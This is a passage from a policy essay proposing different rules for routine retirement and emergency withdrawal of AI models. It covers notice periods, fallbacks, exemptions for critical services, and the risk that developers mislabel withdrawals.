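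According to Anthropic, other developers' models also had the weakness that led to the Fable 5 order. The weakness turned out to be minor, but if the models had shared a serious one, switching suppliers would not have removed it.

Easy switching lets a firm leave any one supplier, but it also makes relying on AI in general more comfortable. Switching can stay easy, but the manual fallback is worth checking separately, because a successful move from one model to another doesn't test it.

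### Different rules for routine and emergency withdrawals

The table lists a different proposed approach for each of the two situations. These proposals are judgments based on a handful of cases, and the exact periods are debatable.

| | Routine retirement | Emergency withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Cost, low use or a better model | Serious harm that continues while the model runs |
| Speed | End date set at launch, with a reminder six months ahead for businesses and 90 days for the public | Within hours for the dangerous function, or for the whole model if the developer can't separate it |
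| Replacement | Customers test one before the end date | Customers use a fallback they have already tested |
| Critical services | Same date, with extensions if needed | Exemptions of days or weeks, with human checks |
| Attached users | Export of chats, and limited access if the model is safe | Export of chats, an explanation and a link to support |
| Afterward | Developer keeps the weights | Developer keeps the weights, publishes its reasons and sets a date for review |

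The main argument for giving long notice of routine retirements is that it has few drawbacks when the model is safe. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before retiring o3, so that much notice is evidently practical, but nobody has shown that it would have satisfied the people who had 15 days to prepare for losing GPT-4o.

In an emergency, the developer should not wait for customers to finish testing. If it catches the fault early, withdrawing the model may not disrupt them much. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content that needed attention. The Pentagon's exemptions were reasonable when officials objected to a supplier's terms, but an exemption from a safety withdrawal keeps a faulty model running where mistakes matter most. A critical service should get one only if stopping at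 once would be more dangerous, and only until a fallback is ready.

The proposal gives developers an incentive to mislabel withdrawals. A developer could call a retirement an emergency to save money by skipping the notice, or treat a dangerous fault as routine to keep its revenue. Requiring developers to give their reasons to a regulator would make both harder, though the regulator would need enough access to check them.

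If the emergency affected every supplier's models, a government would have to decide within hours which hospitals, power companies and banks could keep running a model it considered unsafe. To decide sensibly, it would need to know already which of them had practiced working without a model.
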